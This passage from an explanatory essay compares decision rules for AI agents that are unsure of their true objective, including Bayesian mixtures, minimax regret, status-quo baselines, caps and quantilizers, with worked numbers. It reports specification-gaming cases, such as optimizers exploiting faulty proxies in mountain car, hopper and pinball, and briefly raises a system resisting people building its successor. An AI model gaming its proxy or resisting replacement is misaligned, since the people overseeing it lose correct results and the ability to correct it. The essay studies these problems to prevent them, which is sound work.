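A Bayesian stops where the next unit's gain equals its average damage, which is at a depth of $\ln(100/q)$. Maximin stops at $\ln 100$. Neither depends on the floor, provided that it lies lower than the stopping point. Minimax regret balances the gains forgone above the floor against the damage. With a floor at $-D$, it stops at the depth $d$ where

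$$e^d = 100\,(D + 1 - \ln 100).$$

| Rule | Floor | Depth chosen | Damage if the variable matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Any | 4.6 | 100 |
| Bayesian, $q$ = 0.5 | Any | 5.3 | 200 |
| Minimax regret | −10 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Minimax regret | −100 | 9.2 | 9,640 |
| Minimax regret | −1,000 | 11.5 | 99,640 |

As the variable's floor gets lower, the depth grows slowly, but the damage grows nearly in proportion to the floor. The regret-minimizing agent acts like a Bayesian whose probability of disaster falls from 16 percent to 1 percent to 0.1 percent, although only the floor has changed. The high-upside hypothesis pulls the agent toward harm even though the harm grows exponentially.

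The same setup tests Armstrong's claim that a Bayesian designer can do well with rough numbers. If the true $q$ is 0.5, the best depth is worth 430 on average. A designer who guesses 0.25 gets 399, which is only slightly worse, but one who guesses 0.05 gets −240, so the claim holds only for modest errors.

### Caution inside the hypotheses

Armstrong prefers to make an agent careful by changing the utility functions rather than the decision rule. In an earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an agent divides a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. People certainly care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100.

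If the agent maximizes the average of the five known variables, it puts 200 into each and ignores the rest. If it maximizes the expected average of whichever of the 105 variables people care about, it also puts some resources into the unknown ones, but almost nothing into a few "stiff" variables that take far more resources to raise. Armstrong then defines value as the lowest of the variables people care about, because losing any one of them would be terrible. The agent still maximizes an expected value, but once there are 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about at least one of them is almost 99 percent, and the agent acts nearly as if every variable mattered.

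This change would also make minimax regret's choice less extreme. If all the variables are equally easy to increase, the best attainable value is the same whichever 100 of them people care about, so minimax regret and maximin lead to the same even spread. Neglecting most of the list would not yield a large reward under any hypothesis.

Armstrong points out that the method requires knowing the list of variables and that more of each is better. He concedes in the comments that it doesn't really handle adversaries or values that change over time.

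### Demski's doubt about mixtures

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had questioned this confidence in mixtures in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). A weighted average of slightly wrong objectives is also slightly wrong. If optimizing one slightly wrong objective ends badly, he sees no reason why optimizing the average wouldn't eventually end about as badly, though it may take more optimization before it fails.

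His more specific worry concerns the weights. A hypothesis's probability sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, but doesn't guarantee it any part of the outcome. On a first analysis, the true utility function needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. Suppose it has a weight of 0.4, a wrong function has 0.6, and both give scores from 0 to 1. An extreme option scores 1 on the wrong function and 0 on the true one, while a compromise scores 0.55 on both. The weighted averages are 0.6 and 0.55, so the agent takes the extreme option even though it scores 0 on the true function.

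Armstrong replied that this happens only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If the function drops steeply once a key variable is lost, the mixture will avoid that loss, as it does for the disastrous variable above even at $q = 0.01$. Demski agreed that some extra assumption is needed but was unsure that it should be about resources. He saw more promise in the idea that plausible hypotheses should mostly agree because they all fit the same evidence. They agree least about unusual plans, though, and a powerful search is likely to select such plans because they leave more room for extreme scores.

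Minimax regret does better than the mixture on the example with the compromise. The compromise has a regret of 0.45 under both functions, while the extreme option has a regret of 1 under the true one, so the agent compromises whatever the weights. But this depends on the functions sharing a scale. If the wrong function's scores run from 0 to 100 instead, the compromise has a regret of 45 under it, and the agent takes the extreme option. As an alternative, Demski mentions multiplying the scores after raising each to the power of its weight. This product is zero for the extreme option on either scale, so the agent still compromises, though Demski suspects the idea has other problems.

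The *AISC team report* (2023), which takes up Demski's question, explains how correct beliefs about a proxy's errors would help an agent. Suppose a proxy equals the true value plus random error, and the agent picks the option with the highest proxy score. That score is probably inflated, because selection favors positive errors. An agent with correct beliefs about the errors accounts for this. In one of the report's examples, the typical error size varies between options, and the expected true value rises with the proxy score at first, then falls back toward the average for very high scores.

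As an invented example, suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99 percent of options and 20 for the other 1 percent, and both true values and errors are normally distributed. An option that scores 2 then has an expected true value of about 1.6, while one that scores 10 has about 0.025. The Bayesian therefore distrusts very high scores, because they probably reflect large errors.

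The group concludes that Bayesian reasoning can overcome Goodhart's law if the agent has ideal beliefs, but that real designers can't supply those. If the probabilities are poorly estimated, the agent maximizes a proxy for the right average, so Goodhart's law applies to that proxy too. Data about true value are also scarcest for the extreme options, so the result for those options depends heavily on the starting probabilities.

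### Minimax measured from the status quo

The forum post *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* uses the minimum for the narrower purpose of stopping an AI system from making things worse. The designer collects every utility function that might be correct and shifts each one so that its expected value is 0 if the system shuts down immediately. The system then follows the policy whose lowest expected value across these functions is highest. Since shutting down guarantees 0, the chosen policy can't have a negative expected value under any function in the set.

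In the one-variable example, if keeping the variable is the status quo, keeping it scores 0 and sacrificing it scores $G-10$ or −10, so the agent keeps it however large $G$ is. Measuring scores against the status quo also fixes the problem that the client's departure exposed in the call centre. With "Steady" as the status quo, the disaster that costs the company about 50 either way scores 0 for steady and 1 for push. Push's lowest score is now −3, under the solutions hypothesis, so maximin picks steady again.

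A drawback of the guarantee is that the system may be unable to do anything except shut down if the set contains both a utility function and its opposite. The guarantee also depends on the system having all the information its designers have, since a policy that looks harmless on average could be harmful given something only the designers know. The status quo is also hard to evaluate because it includes whatever people would go on to build.

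The system can learn something about human values. In the post's example, outcome $x_1$ is worth 5 under one utility function and 0 under the other, $x_2$ is the reverse, and a compromise is worth 3 under both. If the system will see a signal that points to the right function 75 percent of the time, following the signal is worth 3.75 on average under either function, so the system prefers that to the compromise. But what the system already knows can make such a signal uninformative, so the more information the designers give it for safety, the less it may learn about values.

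One critic feared that a system with a mistaken reward function in its set would resist people who later tried to build a better system without that function. The reply was that the status quo already includes people building the successor, so the system won't leave the successor's goals worse off than they would have been, unless those goals are missing from its set.

The same critic pointed out that the system would spend all its effort on a function with scores far below the others. Starting every function at 0 mostly prevents this, but a function that is hard to raise still gets most of the resources. Suppose raising one function by 1 takes 1 unit of resources and raising another by 1 takes 99. A system with 100 units then raises each by 1, although it could have raised the first by 100.

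### A value missing from the set

All these methods work best when the true utility function is in the set. Armstrong answered Demski by defining human preferences as the output of a specified procedure, which puts them in the set by construction but requires an enormous set. Another commenter proposed a weaker condition, that if people would veto a plan, at least one hypothesis in the set also rules it out. This is enough for the status-quo rule but not for minimax regret, which weighs a plan's loss under one hypothesis against the gains forgone under the others. A larger set contains more hypotheses under which those gains are enormous.

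If no hypothesis includes something that matters, the choice of rule makes no difference. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about an agent with limited resources that maximizes a proxy covering only some features of the world. At the proxy's maximum, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted feature, spend the freed resources on one that the proxy counts, and score higher.

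In Neth's example, true value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and the agent must keep $2^x + 2^y$ at or below 20. An agent that maximizes only happiness ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at 0. If it starts from 3 of each, total value falls from 6 to 4.25, when the best possible total was about 6.6. If it starts from 2 of each, total value rises slightly, because beauty can't go below zero. The harm therefore depends on how low the feature missing from the agent's objective can go and how much of it there was to lose.

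Neth notes that using several proxies doesn't fully solve this, since all of them can miss the same feature. The proof also applies to the three rules compared here. Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses and none includes beauty. Under each one, reward increases with at least one other feature and doesn't decrease with any. If the agent reduces beauty and uses the freed resources to increase every feature that raises reward under some hypothesis, the outcome improves under every hypothesis, so the average and minimum rise and every regret falls. An agent following any of the three rules would continue until no beauty was left.

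## Changes to the regret rule that weaken the pull

If the true goal is among the hypotheses, a designer can try to keep the benefits of regret while reducing the influence of high-upside hypotheses. The earlier example with three options can be used to compare six ways to do this. If the proxy is right, the cautious option A is worth 4, the proxy-leaning option B is worth 8, and the exploit E is worth 20. If the proxy is wrong, A, B and E are worth 9, 3 and −10. Under plain minimax regret the agent picks B, but it would pick E if E's value when the proxy is right were above 27.

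The table gives the agent's pure choice under each change. The scores are largest regrets, so the agent picks the option with the lowest score, except for the ratio, where it picks the highest.

| Change | Score, A / B / E | Choice | Choice if E's claimed value keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 / 12 / 19 | B | E, above 27 |
| Cap all values at 9 | 5 / 6 / 19 | A | A |
| Rescale each hypothesis to run from 0 to 1 | 1 / 0.75 / 1 | B | B |
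| Use the worst-case ratio to the best option | 0.20 / 0.33 / −1.11 | B | B |
| Measure regret against the median option | 4 / 0 / 13 | B | B |
| Measure regret against A | 0 / 6 / 19 | A | A |
| Remove E before computing regret | 4 / 6 / – | A | A |

With these numbers, every change stops the agent from picking E. But rescaling, the ratio and the median still make it pick B, which is worth 3 instead of 9 if the proxy is wrong. The changes that bring back A each require the designer to supply a cap, a trusted option or a way of recognizing exploits.

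### Capping values

With a cap of 9, any value above 9 counts as 9. E's claimed value then adds only 1 to the regret of A and B under the proxy hypothesis, and the agent picks A. At a cap of exactly 10, A and B tie at 6, and at a cap between 10 and 20, the agent still picks B. If the cap is 3 or less, A and B have the same value under both hypotheses, so the agent can't tell them apart.

The designer therefore needs a cap in the right range, and the upper end depends on the harm B does. If the proxy is wrong, B is worth 6 less than A. The cap must therefore be below 10, which is 6 more than A's proxy value of 4. A designer who knew these numbers for every option would already know a lot about where the proxy fails.

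A cap also ignores real gains above it. Suppose the agent finds an option G worth 20 if the proxy is right and 3.5 if it is wrong. Plain minimax regret picks G, whose largest regret is 5.5. With a cap of 9, G's 20 counts as only 9, so A's largest regret falls to 5 and the agent picks A. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, G is worth 11.75 on average and A is worth 6.5.

For an agent that acts repeatedly, the cap has to apply to the total reward. Capping the reward at 0.5 per step limits the total to 10 if the discount factor is 0.95, but an agent that takes 1,000 steps without discounting could still collect 500.

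### Rescaling each hypothesis

A designer who can't specify a cap could instead rescale the values under each hypothesis so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. If the proxy is right, A, B and E then score 0, 0.25 and 1. If it is wrong, they score 1, 0.68 and 0. B has the lowest maximum regret, 0.75. As E's claimed value rises, B's maximum regret approaches 1 but never reaches it, while E's is always 1 because E is the worst option if the proxy is wrong.

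Rescaling makes the agent leave A earlier than plain regret does. At a claimed value of 9, plain regret still picks A, but the rescaled rule picks B. This happens because E's value of −10 widens the range under the second hypothesis to 19 points, so B's loss of 6 counts as only 0.32. If E were worth −100, B's loss would count as 0.06, even though B itself would be no better.

The rule also treats low-stakes and high-stakes hypotheses alike. If there are only two options, and each is better under one hypothesis, both have a largest regret of 1. An option that gains 0.01 if the proxy is right and loses a million if it is wrong would therefore tie with leaving things alone.

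### Using a ratio

The ratio rule that suited the seller with no known top price also helps here, but only slightly. If the proxy is right, A gets 4/20 of the best value and B gets 8/20. If it is wrong, B gets 3/9 and E's ratio is negative. B has the highest worst-case ratio at any claimed value above 12, so the ratio rule switches from A to B at 12, while plain regret switches at 10.

The agent never picks E, because a negative ratio is lower than any positive one. It would still pick a less harmful exploit if the claimed value were high enough. If E were worth 1 when the proxy is wrong, for example, its worst ratio would be 1/9, and the agent would choose it once E's claimed value passed 72.

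The choice also depends on where zero is set on the value scale. Adding 10 to every value under the proxy hypothesis moves the choice from B back to A. If E's claimed value is 30, adding 200 to every value under both hypotheses moves the choice from B to E, because E's worst ratio becomes 0.909 and B's becomes 0.904. If every option has a negative value, as in the call centre's disaster, the worse option gets the higher ratio, since steady's −50 divided by push's −49 is 1.02.

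Hartline calls this dependence on zero a standard critique among economists, since adding a constant to someone's payoffs doesn't change how they should behave. He answers that zero has a clear meaning in a market, where it stands for no sale. He also compares a robust auction to an estate agent or online marketplace that charges a percentage of the price, so a seller naturally judges the auction's cost as a percentage. An agent's reward function often has no such zero, though a designer could use the outcome of shutting the system down as zero.

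In the pricing problem, Anunrojwong and colleagues found that if the seller knows buyers' average value, the best rule for the ratio scores at least 93 percent of the best possible result on regret, but can fall to 68 percent on guaranteed revenue. If the seller knows only the lower and upper bounds, the best rule for the ratio has a worst score of 31 percent across the criteria. Their compromise method picks the option whose lowest score across all three criteria is highest. In the example, it would pick B, which scores at least 75 percent on each criterion, while A scores only 60 percent on the ratio.

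### Measuring regret against the median

Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each option under each scenario with the median option instead of with the best one. This suits a decision-maker whom others will later judge against the typical available result. If the proxy is right, the median of 4, 8 and 20 is 8, and if it is wrong, the median of 9, 3 and −10 is 3. B is the median both times, so its regret is zero. If the proxy is right, E's claimed value could be anything above 8 without changing the median.

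They recommend comparing with the median for planners who worry that firms will propose decoys, because the method in their Lemma 1 for steering the choice with one extra option doesn't work against the median. Comparing with the mean does not give this protection. In the example, an agent using the mean would pick E once E's claimed value passed 44.

One extra option can still change the choice under the median rule. With only A and B, the median is the midpoint, 6, under both hypotheses. A falls at most 2 short of it and B at most 3, so the agent picks A. Adding E makes B the middle option, and the agent switches to B. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example in which a planner carries out none of three projects, but carries out two if the third is unavailable. Their example uses the mean, which equals the median in that case.

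Copies of an option are a bigger problem. Suppose the agent finds three slightly different versions of E, each worth about 20 if the proxy is right and −10 if it is wrong. They are a majority of the five options, so the median takes the same values. E's regret is then zero, and the agent picks it. Plain minimax regret would still pick B, because copies don't change the best available value. This is an inference from the definition, but it matters for an agent that searches for high proxy scores, since one loophole often allows many variations.

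### Measuring regret against a trusted option

Baseline regret is the shortfall from a fixed trusted option. With A as the baseline, A's regret is zero, B's largest regret is 6 and E's is 19. E's claimed value doesn't matter, because the agent gets no penalty for missing it. The rule that measures every utility function relative to the outcome of shutting down is also a form of baseline regret.

The drawback is that the agent leaves A only for an option that is at least as good under every hypothesis. Suppose it finds an option C that is worth 12 if the proxy is right, which is 8 more than A, and 8.9 if the proxy is wrong, which is 0.1 less than A. The agent still stays with A. If the designer had chosen B as the baseline, the agent would never pick A, because A is worth 4 less than B if the proxy is right. And if A had a fault that none of the hypotheses included, an agent with A as its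 baseline would have no reason to correct it.

Finding a safe baseline can be hard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that doing nothing is often, but not always, a safe fallback. If a car's control system is about to steer into a wall, shutting the system off isn't enough, because something still has to steer. A less capable system might be safer but may not be able to take over from a more capable one without an accident.

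Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, soften the rule with probabilities. Their agent watches demonstrations and infers which reward functions are likely. For each one, it computes a margin $m$, which is the policy's value minus the demonstrator's. It then maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[m] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}[m],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[m]$ is the average margin and CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over only the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent. The designer picks $\lambda$ between 0, for full caution, and 1, for the plain average. If A is the baseline and the two hypotheses are equally likely, an agent with $\lambda$ above about 0.025 picks C over A. It never picks B or E, because their average margins are negative.

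Brown and colleagues tested this on a small grid of white and red cells with an exit in one corner. The agent saw one demonstration, which kept to white cells and didn't cover the top right of the grid. The agent then drew 2,000 reward functions that fit the demonstration and used the worst 5 percent of them for the cautious part. At $\lambda = 0$, it avoided red cells completely, and as $\lambda$ rose, it began taking shortcuts through them.

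A version that used the policy's value instead of its margin over the demonstrator took a shortcut through a red cell even at $\lambda = 0$. Some of the sampled reward functions penalized white cells too, so a long detour over white cells scored poorly in the worst cases. The baseline avoided red cells because it penalized a policy only for doing worse than the demonstrator, who had never entered one.

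The baseline version beat two older methods, one that plans against the worst reward function and one that ignores risk, on both the average margin and the worst 5 percent. Brown and colleagues show the size of the difference only in graphs. They scored the policies on the same 2,000 reward functions that the agent planned with, so the test doesn't show how the policies perform if the true reward is missing from the sample.

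In the other experiment, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts, and the cost of neglecting them is uncertain. This version used plain value because there were no demonstrations. An agent that maximized average value never replaced anything. At $\lambda = 0$, where only the worst 1 percent of 2,000 sampled cost functions counted, the agent always replaced the parts of the oldest machines. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ led to much better worst cases with slightly lower average value.

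The method solved a grid with 3,600 cells in about two minutes on a laptop, but it needs a known, discrete environment. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to tasks with continuous states and unknown dynamics. Brown and colleagues also limit how extreme a hypothesis can be by scaling every reward function so that its weight vector has length 1. This scaling doesn't depend on which options are available, whereas rescaling from 0 to 1 does.

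Averaging brings back some of the pull. With A as the baseline and a 10 percent chance that the proxy is wrong, E's average margin is 12.5 and its margin in the worst 5 percent of cases is −19. The agent picks E over A and B once $\lambda$ passes 0.6, or once it passes 0.1 if E's claimed value is 200. At $\lambda = 0$, the most cautious setting, the agent never picks E as long as the proxy has at least a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If that chance is only 1 percent, the proxy is right in most of the worst 5 percent of cases. E's average margin over those cases is then 9, so the agent picks E even at $\lambda = 0$. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

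### Removing extreme options with a quantilizer

In the earlier filter example, removing E from the comparison makes A the choice again, while forbidding E but keeping it in the comparison leaves B. Nobody can inspect every option, so the designer needs a general way to recognize extreme ones.

One approach starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as what people usually do in the same situation. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share $q$ of the trusted distribution. At $q = 1$ the agent imitates that distribution, and it optimizes harder as $q$ gets smaller.

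Suppose people choose A 90 percent of the time, B 9.9 percent and E 0.1 percent. A quantilizer that ranks these options by proxy score with $q = 0.5$ picks A with probability 0.8, B with 0.198 and E with 0.002. At $q = 0.1$, it picks B with probability 0.99 and E with 0.01. The proxy scores affect these probabilities only through their order, so the probabilities stay the same if E's claimed value rises from 20 to a million. Under minimax regret with randomization, E's probability approaches 1 as its claimed value rises.

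A quantilizer raises an action's probability by at most a factor of $1/q$ over the trusted distribution, so expected cost rises by at most the same factor, whatever the cost function is. That limit is ten times for $q = 0.1$ and a hundred times for $q = 0.01$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very probably safe, while someone who searches for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one. However, a tenfold increase in a tiny risk can still be too much if the rotten apple is bad enough.

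A quantilizer is a maximin rule with a particular set of hypotheses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the proxy reward and an unknown remainder, and assumes that the remainder isn't too bad on average over the demonstrations. If the remainder also has an upper limit, some quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimization is best. With neither limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee. The quantilizer's guarantee is therefore useful when the proxy mostly overrates actions, as it does with an exploit, and fails when the proxy can badly underrate them.

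Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies:

- **Mountain car.** The agent should get a car to the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The optimizer parked on the right-hand hill.
- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot should keep moving forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The optimizer leaned until it fell over.
- **Video pinball.** The proxy is the game score, and the designer doesn't want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers. The optimizer trapped it there.

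Quantilizers beat the optimizer on true performance in all three tasks. They did much better than plain imitation of the demonstrations only in hopper, at $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gave quantilizers a guarantee only in pinball, so the experiments don't match the theory well. Carey suggests this is partly because the agents learned from samples of the trusted distribution and only approximated the correct quantilizer.

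A designer who wants a pure choice could use the trusted distribution only as a filter, for example by having the agent drop every option with a probability below 1 percent and apply minimax regret to the rest. This removes E and brings back A, but the result depends on how finely the designer divides the options. If A were split into 100 equally common versions, each would have a probability of 0.9 percent and the filter would remove them all. The filter would also remove a good new treatment that doctors had rarely tried.

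### What quantilizers leave unsolved

Someone still has to choose the distribution and set $q$. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions come from. For $q$, the post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests measuring how well the proxy predicts human judgments on cases not used in training, and optimizing harder only as far as that accuracy justifies. Plain quantilizers always keep the highest proxy scores, but in the post's calculations the best distribution sometimes leaves them out because the estimates there are too unreliable.

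One reader replied that almost any way of restraining an optimizer is optimal for some worst-case problem, so a designer has to ask whether the set of hypotheses behind a particular restraint is the right one. The accuracy measurement also gives little information about situations that never occur in the data, where an exploit is most likely.

Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limit of $1/q$ applies to each decision, so an agent that quantilizes three decisions separately with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely as people would. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests choosing each action in light of the earlier ones, so that the limit applies to the whole plan.

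A quantilizer might also build another agent that maximizes without restraint. MIRI argues that it won't if handing decisions to a maximizer would be bizarre under the trusted distribution, but *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* still lists this as an open problem. The post also acknowledges that a proxy of modest accuracy permits only modest optimization, which would make the agent less capable and might tempt its developers to bypass the limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends measuring this kind of tradeoff on tasks as close as possible to real use.
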